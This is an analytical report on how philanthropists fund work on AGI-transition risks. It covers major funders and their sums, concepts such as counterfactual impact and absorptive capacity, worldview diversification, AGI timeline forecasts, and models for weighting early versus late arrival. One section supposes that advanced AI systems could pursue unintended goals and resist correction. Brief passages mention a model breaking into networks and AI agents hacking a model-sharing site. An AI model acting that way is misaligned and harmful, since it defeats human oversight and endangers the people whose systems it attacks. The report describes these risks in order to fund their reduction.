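# Philanthropic funding strategy for reducing risks from the transition to artificial general intelligence

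## What the AGI transition is and who funds work on its risks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task a human can. The AGI transition is the period in which AI goes from helping with human work to being able to do most of it, and society adjusts. Foundations and wealthy individuals are spending increasing amounts on research, policy work and training that could make this transition safer. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations). It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

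Definitions of AGI differ, which affects forecasts of when it will arrive. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's chapter on the history of this kind of giving, describes AGI as AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It also cites OpenAI's definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition while humans remained better at many tasks with little economic value, so the same person could reasonably forecast a different date for each definition. Many funders avoid the term and write of "transformative AI", by which they usually mean AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

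### The risks that funders name

The oldest worry in the field is loss of human control. Developers train AI systems on data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so they cannot directly tell what goals a system will pursue, and a system more capable than its overseers might resist correction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, warns in its call for applications that AI could replace the human species entirely if humanity is careless. The call quotes a one-sentence 2023 statement in which heads of AI companies and prominent researchers listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics, as Campos and Schiff note, consider these dangers speculative. Past cases cannot settle the matter, because human extinction has no precedent.

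Malicious use is a different problem because the AI does what its user wants. The danger is that it gives a few people abilities that used to require rare skill. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can break into computer networks on its own, and the prospect of models that help make biological weapons. Funders are especially worried about how many people could use biology to do harm. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, thousands of individuals could already manufacture dangerous pathogens, and the number will grow as the methods spread.

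Power could become extremely concentrated even if AI systems follow instructions and no terrorist misuses them. A government or company that can do most of its work with AI needs the cooperation of fewer people, so it has less reason to heed them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund dedicated two tracks of its 2026 grant round to this risk, each with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom Track concerns concentrations of authority that suppress speech, hoard resources and perpetuate tyranny, and the Fairness Track concerns AI that enriches a privileged few at everyone else's expense. Remedies for different risks can conflict, since letting very few people or organizations control the most powerful systems makes misuse harder but a seizure of power easier.

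### How the sector grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of the field's first organisations, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. It originally aimed to hasten AGI but, according to Campos and Schiff, turned to the dangers in 2005 after its staff realised that a superintelligence might harm humans or even drive them extinct. A small circle of private donors funded the work for years. Campos and Schiff place the turning point in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute and joined Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. The pledge far exceeded everything philanthropists had spent on AI safety until then, and OpenAI aimed to build AGI as well as to make it beneficial.

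Open Philanthropy began its AI risk programme in 2016 under Holden Karnofsky and soon became the sector's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023. It had developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and its funding spread the movement's ways of thinking through the field. Campos and Schiff say the importance of this funding is hard to overstate. They also report the complaint that AI safety had become a "near-monoculture", which they attribute partly to the close-knit online community around Yudkowsky.

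In November 2022, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a large donor, and the release of ChatGPT brought AI risk to the attention of the public and governments. Funders then moved a good part of their effort from technical research to policy. Funding rose unevenly. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds totalling $5.4 million in 2020, about $19 million in 2021, $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Coefficient's steep increase came later, and its expected commitments for 2026 are about three times what Open Philanthropy had granted for AI risk in all the years to 2023.

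### The established funders

Coefficient Giving is a staffed grantmaker that spends mostly one couple's fortune. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, and its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory for applicants and donors. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, and it approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, which does research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. These commitments may take years to pay out. Coefficient describes a $68 million grant to the research group Epoch AI, for example, that runs for three years. Its biosecurity grants are additional, and came to $30 million in 2024, $65 million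 in 2025 and over $150 million so far in 2026.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is mainly an adviser, and most of the money it moves does not pass through its own funds. It offers tailored recommendations to donors who give over $1 million a year, who can follow the advice themselves or pay into one of Longview's funds (*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*). The fund most relevant to AGI raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations (*Frontier AI Fund*).

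SFF is a "virtual fund": it collects and evaluates applications, but donors decide where their money goes. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn's donations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by their websites' descriptions and put AI's share of the funding at 86 percent and biosecurity's at 7 percent. More than a quarter of the 2025 total was matching pledges, which are conditional on recipients raising money elsewhere, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

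The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that its 2026 Main Round came to $63.64 million, against an estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Its list of grants names Moskovitz as a second donor beside Tallinn, with two amounts for each organisation that both support. If the second amount is Moskovitz's, as the order of the names suggests, his share is about $29 million. So the round grew largely because Moskovitz, who is behind the biggest funder, also began to give through this smaller one.

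The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps quickly. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, started it in 2023, and it has raised $30 million in three years. Smaller funds accept money from anyone. The Long-Term Future Fund has made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017, many of which were a project's first funding. It is now closing, and EA Funds, which housed it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that starts with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000. Manifund, an open platform where individuals with their own budgets publicly choose projects to fund, made 234 grants in 2025. The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund put over $1 million into frontier AI risks in the first half of 2026.

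The yearly totals below for Coefficient and SFF come from their own announcements. The totals for other funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which says that many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical AI safety, security, field-building) | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | under $30M | over $60M | about $177M by June |
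| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $24M | $34.9M | $63.6M (Main Round) |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | no figure | $30M | $100M planned |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | no figure | $10M | $20M (estimate) |
| Manifund | no figure | $6M | about $3M by mid-year |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the funding in 2025. The true share is uncertain because some funders give to others who regrant the money, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Coefficient's share may fall if the OpenAI Foundation and people who became rich at AI companies give as much as many in the field expect.

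### Terms for comparing grants

If a donor has $100 million and gives away $5 million this year, the donor's spending rate, the share of capital given away each year, is 5 percent. If all $5 million goes to one laboratory, the first million pays for the best researchers who have applied, the second for good ones, and the fifth perhaps for people the laboratory would have turned down a year earlier. This is an example of diminishing returns, where each further dollar spent on the same work in the same period achieves less than the one before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software accounts for this by having each evaluator enter a curve for every applicant that gives the value of one more dollar at each level of funding.

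The marginal grant is the one a fund would make with the next available dollar, and the first it would cut if its budget later fell. A fund that has ranked ten proposals and can afford seven will spend a new donation on the eighth. The donation does not support the top-ranked proposal, however good it is, so the fund's past successes are a poor guide to what more money would achieve.

Counterfactual impact is what a grant achieves beyond what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who receives a grant for a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If she had not done the work, one of them would probably have found her results, so her grant achieved much less than her publications suggest. Longview Philanthropy considers counterfactual impact for every grant it investigates, but it can remain in dispute for years, as it has for Open Philanthropy's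 $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped the company succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety. If the money made no difference to OpenAI's progress, that influence alone has to justify the $30 million.

Absorptive capacity is how much money the organisations in a field can use well within a given time. A laboratory of ten people cannot turn $50 million into good research in a year, because it would first have to hire and train many more people. EA Funds argues that the field's shortage of organisations, and of people able to found them, is greater than its shortage of money will soon be, and that a first cheque of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs. It is also raising money for a fund based on this argument. Coefficient Giving,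 which does not need to raise money for such a fund, also reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that its own growth depends mainly on staff time. It also holds that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, because they need months or years to expand.

In this report, a "layered portfolio" is a set of grants spread over several layers of protection, so that harm follows only if several fail. The phrase has no standard definition in the literature. A layer is one kind of work that lowers the risk, such as alignment research or defences against pandemics. If two layers each fail one time in five, and independently, both fail one time in twenty-five. If whatever defeats the first also defeats the second, both fail one time in five, and the second adds no protection. Having several kinds of funder protects against the blind spots of any one of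 them. This is a separate safeguard, because ten funders might all support the same laboratory, while a single funder might cover every layer.

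## How much of a giving budget should go to AI risk

Before choosing between laboratories and policy groups, a donor has to decide how much to give to AI risk, since the same money could buy malaria nets or support climate policy. Many funders compare causes by scale (how much harm a solution would prevent), tractability (how much progress extra money would bring) and neglectedness (how little others already spend).

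### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Some invented numbers show how scale and tractability combine. Suppose that $1 billion in grants lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by one in ten thousand. The grants would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, or about $31 per year of life if the average person has 40 years left. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) cites GiveWell's estimate of about $100 per year of life for its top charity, which distributes malaria nets. On these figures, a dollar spent on AI risk saves about three times as many years of life as a dollar spent on nets. If the same grants lower the chance by only one in a million, a year of life costs about $3,100, and nets are about thirty times more cost-effective. The scale is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from tractability, which nobody can measure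 directly.

Neglectedness is easier to estimate. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that this was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

AI giving has since grown quickly. The sums in the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts climate giving at $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion in 2024. If climate giving has stayed at that level, it is six to ten times AI giving in 2026, compared with 20 to 32 times in 2025. Coefficient seems to have counted AI funding more broadly, so its ratio of 20 is not comparable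 with these. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* gives a narrower figure of $6 billion for 2024, apparently for foundations alone, which is only about three times the 2026 AI total. All these ratios exclude government and company spending.

How much the growth lowers the value of another dollar depends on how fast returns diminish. Under a common rule of thumb, each doubling of spending brings the same amount of progress, so tripling spending leaves the next dollar worth a third as much. A comment on *Against much financial risk tolerance* cites a slower decline, which Open Philanthropy estimated for GiveWell's top charities, with 10 percent more spending lowering marginal cost-effectiveness by 3.8 percent. At that rate, the next dollar keeps about two thirds of its value after spending triples. The alternatives are also getting more money. *Coefficient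 Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient acknowledging that further donations through GiveWell will achieve less than in the past couple of years. So AI risk is clearly less neglected than in 2024, but this alone is a weak reason to move money out of it.

### What an outside donor can add

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving also claimed that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Since the comparison is with other AI safety grants, the claim is useful to a donor who has already chosen AI risk, but it does not show that AI risk is a better cause than malaria.

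Part of the advantage comes from grants that Good Ventures will not make. Coefficient gives the example of conservative groups that could do influential work on AI policy. Policy groups also need funders who suit their politics and location, so a group working on European policy benefits from European donors.

Many grantees want no single funder to supply more than half of their income, so a dollar from another donor allows them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. The value of this implicit match depends on the grantee. If a dollar there does 1.5 times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, the two dollars together do 3 units of good. Good Ventures gives up 1 unit elsewhere, so the outside donor has added 2. The donor adds 5 units if the grantee is three times as good as the margin, but the match adds nothing beyond the donor's own dollar if the grantee is no better than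 the margin.

Coefficient also expects other funders to notice things it misses. It was slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. It has since caught up, raising its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its remaining argument, that the whole field is short of money, is a reason to give to AI risk, but not a reason to think another donor's dollar is worth a multiple of Good Ventures' marginal dollar, which goes to the same field.

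Coefficient gave no calculation for the range, and it made the claim while recruiting donors who would give at least $250,000 a year. Money has since reached some of the gaps it described. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Moskovitz is giving about $5 million through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which evaluators advise several donors, on top of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia, plans to give about $100 million in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years. By the bulletin's figures, other funders gave 38 cents for every Coefficient dollar in 2025 and expect to give 85 cents in 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose money some watchdogs cannot take, the 2026 figure is 60 cents.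 Grantees now have more choice of a second funder, so each dollar from outside Coefficient makes less difference.

On the other hand, Good Ventures has probably had to accept weaker marginal grants as its spending rose, which raises the multiple on any gap that remains. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also noted in July 2026 that most of the growth comes from funders who have been in the field for years. *We need unhobbled donors*, by someone who works in AI safety communications and policy, argues that these funders still avoid risky and political projects, and that small donors can start organisations that larger donors later expand. A multiple of two to five is still plausible for a donor who can find projects that Good Ventures cannot or will not support. A donor who only adds to what Coefficient already funds should expect a multiple of about one.

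### Splitting a budget between worldviews

Coefficient practises worldview diversification, which means putting significant money behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible, rather than giving everything to the cause with the highest estimate. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, morals and method that favours one kind of giving. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* names four, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals.

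Karnofsky illustrates the case against this practice with hens. Corporate campaigns spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years that are 25 percent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. For someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's, that is 10,000 times as good as malaria nets. For someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a morally relevant way, it is worth nothing. The two causes would be about equally good only under a very narrow range of moral weights, so one of them is probably far better. Even a 1 percent chance that the first view is right would favour spending the whole budget on hens, because the campaigns would then be 10,000 times as good. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist who achieves nothing suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy.

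The main practical argument against putting the whole budget into the best worldview is diminishing returns. Suppose a funder splits ten equal sums among ten worldviews, and one sum does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others. The even split achieves 14 units. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good, so putting all ten sums into the best worldview would achieve about 10. On these assumptions, concentration beats an even split only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky thought in 2016 that returns would diminish this way above tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient now commits over $1 billion a year to AI safety, so it is well past that threshold unless the field's growth has raised it a long way.

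There is also a moral argument for splitting the budget. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to use resources before knowing which of them would be rich. Karnofsky thinks they would want the rich one to fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while the others would gain far more. Coefficient Giving now relies most on the claim that worldviews cannot be compared on a common scale, because they differ on what kind of thing matters. It admits that this view is controversial and that splitting money this way does not maximise impact by any single standard.

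Critics think funders should attempt the comparison anyway. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) argues that a funder would probably satisfy its own preferences better by estimating how much it values outcomes in different causes, then pursuing the greatest total value. A fixed split between AI risk and hen welfare already implies a rate of exchange between what the last dollar buys in each, even if the funder never writes that rate down. When opportunities in one cause improve and the split stays the same, the implied rate changes even though the funder's values have not. Karnofsky answers that most numbers in an explicit calculation would be too poorly grounded to trust.

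A compromise is to split money in proportion to one's best guess of each cause's value. In the simulations of *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, this rule came closer on average to the ideal allocation than either of two more formal rules. However, a split that is close to the ideal can still lose a lot of value if one cause is far better than the others.

AI safety received about a third of Coefficient's giving in 2025. It may receive about half in 2026, when Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in total, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has firmer convictions about AI risk, gave 86 percent of its funding to AI safety in 2025.

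These arguments apply mainly to very large funders. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is best. A small donor's gift won't use up the best opportunities in any cause, so the donor can reasonably give everything to whichever cause looks best at the margin.

### Funders who rank the risks differently

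Many foundations that worry about AI give catastrophe low priority. In October 2025, ten of them launched Humanity AI, a coalition that has committed $500 million over five years. Its members include the MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, protection for artists, work, and personal security. The members planned to coordinate grants at first, then pool money in 2026 in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The coalition's average of $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

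The two camps overlap. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to meetings where leading scientists from around the world discuss how to reduce risks from AI (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). But the coalition's priorities mostly concern harms that people can already observe, such as deepfakes, companion chatbots for children, and the loss of entry-level jobs.

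The strongest objection to funding work on catastrophic risk is that, without precedents, nobody can check whether a grant lowered the chance of a catastrophe. A donor could therefore justify almost anything by multiplying a made-up probability by billions of lives.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the original case was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". The objection applies to this reply too, because a low probability could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. More recent evidence strengthens the case somewhat. Coefficient cites a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters judged that AI able to match top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Models reached some of those capabilities within months. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where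 developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start, to help analyse the breach.

Berger had worked on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as colleagues believed. In the Coefficient Giving letter, he writes that rapid progress now looks like the default, but that extrapolating this way is also how bubbles form. The evidence makes it reasonable to plan for severe harm from AI, but a donor cannot tell from it whether $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand or one in a million. A donor who distrusts such figures can still fund work, such as defences against epidemics, that would also be useful against smaller disasters.

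### Donors committed to other causes

A donor who gives nothing to AI risk may still have to take AI into account. Writing from within the field of alternative proteins, Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that if transformative AI has a 25 to 60 percent chance of arriving within five years, grantmakers in every field should prepare for it. Conrad cites the 2024 US election as a precedent. Global health funders knew that Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, yet the closure of the US aid agency USAID caught most of them unprepared.

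Conrad puts the chance that some version of the thesis is true at about 70 percent, and would begin with grants that would still be worthwhile if advanced AI arrives soon. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation becomes the obstacle, and lobbying for approval is worth more than it seems today. Some projects outside a funder's current strategy might be 10 to 100 times better than its usual threshold if AI arrives soon. One objection is that someone who believes these forecasts should move to AI risk altogether. Conrad takes it seriously but expects few grantmakers to switch, partly because their skills and contacts are worth most in the field they know.

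How much AGI timelines affect the case for a grant depends on when its benefits arrive. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models a donor who chooses each year between fast and slow interventions. In one example, the fast kind does five times as much good as the slow kind in the first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. Leaving aside discounting, the fast kind is better only if the donor expects AGI to eliminate about three quarters or more of the slow kind's benefits. Forecasts of AGI hardly affect the case for malaria nets, which protect people soon after they arrive, but they matter much more for a twenty-year programme to build up an export industry. *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* includes a similar view on nets from an Against Malaria Foundation employee, who works on making net distributions more efficient and finds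 that AGI timelines do not matter in that work.

Coefficient Giving has started to apply this thinking to its own global health work, most of which, it admits, does not consider transformative AI. Its *Request for Proposals*, open until August 2026, offered $10 million to $30 million for projects that prepare for it, with particular attention to the global poor. In one scenario, AI compresses decades of medical discovery into a few years, and clinical trials, regulators and distribution become the limits on better health. In another, AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poor countries had counted on for growth, which also reduces the tax revenue that pays for their health systems.

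The example projects include a study, costing under $100,000, of which stages of drug development would remain bottlenecks despite AI, and a 12-to-18-month programme on how poor countries could raise revenue as labour taxes fall. Larger grants could start an organisation that designs faster and cheaper trials. The call excludes work on catastrophic risks, which Coefficient handles through a separate fund, and ordinary projects that use AI as a tool in health or education. Even at $30 million, the call would be 1.5 percent of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026.

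## Planning under uncertain timelines

After setting a budget for AI risk, a donor must decide whether to fund work that helps within a year or work that takes ten. The better choice depends on when AGI arrives. Well-informed forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, so a donor needs a plan that does reasonably well across several arrival dates.

### Current forecasts

The shortest timelines come mostly from people who build the most advanced systems or study them closely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, saw a 50 percent chance that "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, would arrive by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories, three to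 six years after that. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The main new evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development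 (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and progress becomes much faster. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

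Survey panels expect AGI later still. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. This definition is close to "AI that can automate all white-collar work", so most of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures Project comes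 from disagreement about timing rather than different definitions.

Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus fall in between. In February 2026 they gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, under a definition that includes robotics, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The same review shows how much question wording matters. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20 percent chance that it could automate all occupations by 2079. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

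Recent results favour the shorter timelines. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had greatly underestimated the pace, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

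A forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about AGI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that some people have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize.

Forecasts also change quickly. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied by November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains that he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but within three months came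 to expect it by 2030. A donor should therefore expect to revise any set of weights, and decide in advance which events would justify a revision.

### Turning forecasts into three scenarios

It helps donors to group the years in which AGI might arrive into a few periods, such as within about 3 years (by the end of 2029), in 3 to 10 years (2030 to 2036), and later. The table splits three of the forecasts this way. Most of the cells are rough interpolations, because the forecasters did not use these periods. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in effect gave AGI a 20 percent chance by 2039 (25 percent of 80 percent), which suggests about 16 percent by 2036.

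| Forecast | By end of 2029 | 2030 to 2036 | After 2036 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 4% | 12% | 84% |
| Metaculus | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Lifland and colleagues | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 33% | 22% | 45% |

Legg's forecast does not belong in this average, because minimal AGI is a lower bar than the others.

A simple average is crude, but it makes each forecast's contribution easy to see. If the donor halves the weight of the expert panel because experts have underestimated the pace of progress, the chance of AGI by 2029 rises only from 33 to 39 percent. If the donor leaves out the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, the chance falls to about 15 percent, so the weight on short timelines depends heavily on how far the donor trusts that one small group.

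### Why the likeliest scenario need not get the most money

In the average above, the most likely scenario is that AGI arrives after 2036, but people would then have at least another ten years to prepare, with more money and better knowledge. If AGI arrives in 2028, nearly all the preparation will have to come from people who are already doing this work or start very soon.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a formula for comparing work aimed at AGI that arrives soon, within 20 years of 2015, with work aimed at AGI that arrives later, 20 to 70 years after 2015. The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing that problem times the chance that the extra work solves it.

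To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that situation the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources spent, which is the rule of thumb that each doubling of spending brings the same progress. The value of one more dollar is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the relevant resources that anyone will have spent by the time AGI arrives. Work done now may also miss its target, so the model multiplies by n, which measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. If m is proportional to n/r for both problems, the ratio of their values is:

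v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Their median estimates were 0.22 for the ratio of the probability of early AGI to that of late AGI, 1.5 for the ratio of relevance, and 10 for the ratio of resources. The product of the three is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AGI was worth about three times as much as extra work on late AGI, even though the researchers thought early AGI less than a quarter as likely.

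This result is fragile. Estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 the answer drops to 0.46, which favours work aimed at late AGI. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the value of another dollar fell only with the square root of total resources, the median estimates would give about 1.0, and the two kinds of work would be equally valuable.

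The formula also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. A second model assumes instead that work attracts more work, so the effort on each problem grows exponentially. If a donor raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1 percent, it stays 1 percent higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. The value of a donor's contribution therefore depends on its size relative to h, the work already done on the problem, and the ratio becomes p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S). With p(S)/p(L) at 0.22 and a median estimate of 3 for h(L)/h(S), the result is 0.66, which makes late AGI about 1.5 times as good a target. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

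Updating the first calculation to 2026 uses the average weights from the table and assumes that philanthropists keep spending $2 billion a year, roughly this year's total. If AGI arrives after 3, 7 or 20 years, they will have spent $6 billion, $14 billion or $40 billion. The update keeps the 2015 estimate that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to the earliest scenario as to the latest, and uses 1.25 for the middle one.

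| AGI arrives | Probability | Relevance of today's work | Total resources | Value of the next dollar (latest scenario = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 33% | 1.5 | $6 billion | 7.3 |
| 2030 to 2036 | 22% | 1.25 | $14 billion | 1.7 |
| After 2036 or never | 45% | 1 | $40 billion | 1 |

Relevance and resources together favour the earliest scenario over the latest by a factor of ten (1.5 × 40/6). The next dollar should therefore go to work aimed at early AGI unless early AGI is less than a tenth as likely as late AGI. The ratio of early to late probability is about 0.5 for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and 70 for Lifland and colleagues, so both forecasts favour early AGI. In 2015 the researchers disagreed most about resources, where the highest estimate was about 20 times the lowest. Today the probability ratios of these two groups differ by a factor of nearly 150.

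For a donor with weights near the average, the choice of model matters more. If past work has been split evenly between early and late AGI, the second model gives 0.73, a tenth of the first model's result. The donor should therefore aim grants for direct research or security at early AGI. Grants that mainly bring people into the field are worth slightly more if aimed at late AGI.

These ratios apply to the next dollar, and they shrink as funders spend more on the earliest scenario. Funders would have to raise spending on that scenario from $6 billion to about $44 billion before the advantage disappeared. Organisations could not absorb that much in three years, so the supply of good projects would limit spending first. How fast a donor should spend overall is a separate calculation.

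### Which work to do early

The formula treats all work on a scenario alike, but some kinds of work lose much more value than others when started late. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, begins with a reason to wait: people foresee the distant future poorly. Research on a distant danger may address the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or turn out to be work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

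Some work gains from an early start because its benefits accumulate. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course early wastes less effort. Training and better management help for longer if they come early. Growing the field can have the largest effect, and Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Research in which each step depends on the one before may also benefit from an early start, because adding people later cannot speed it up much. Ord was least sure of this point, since examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

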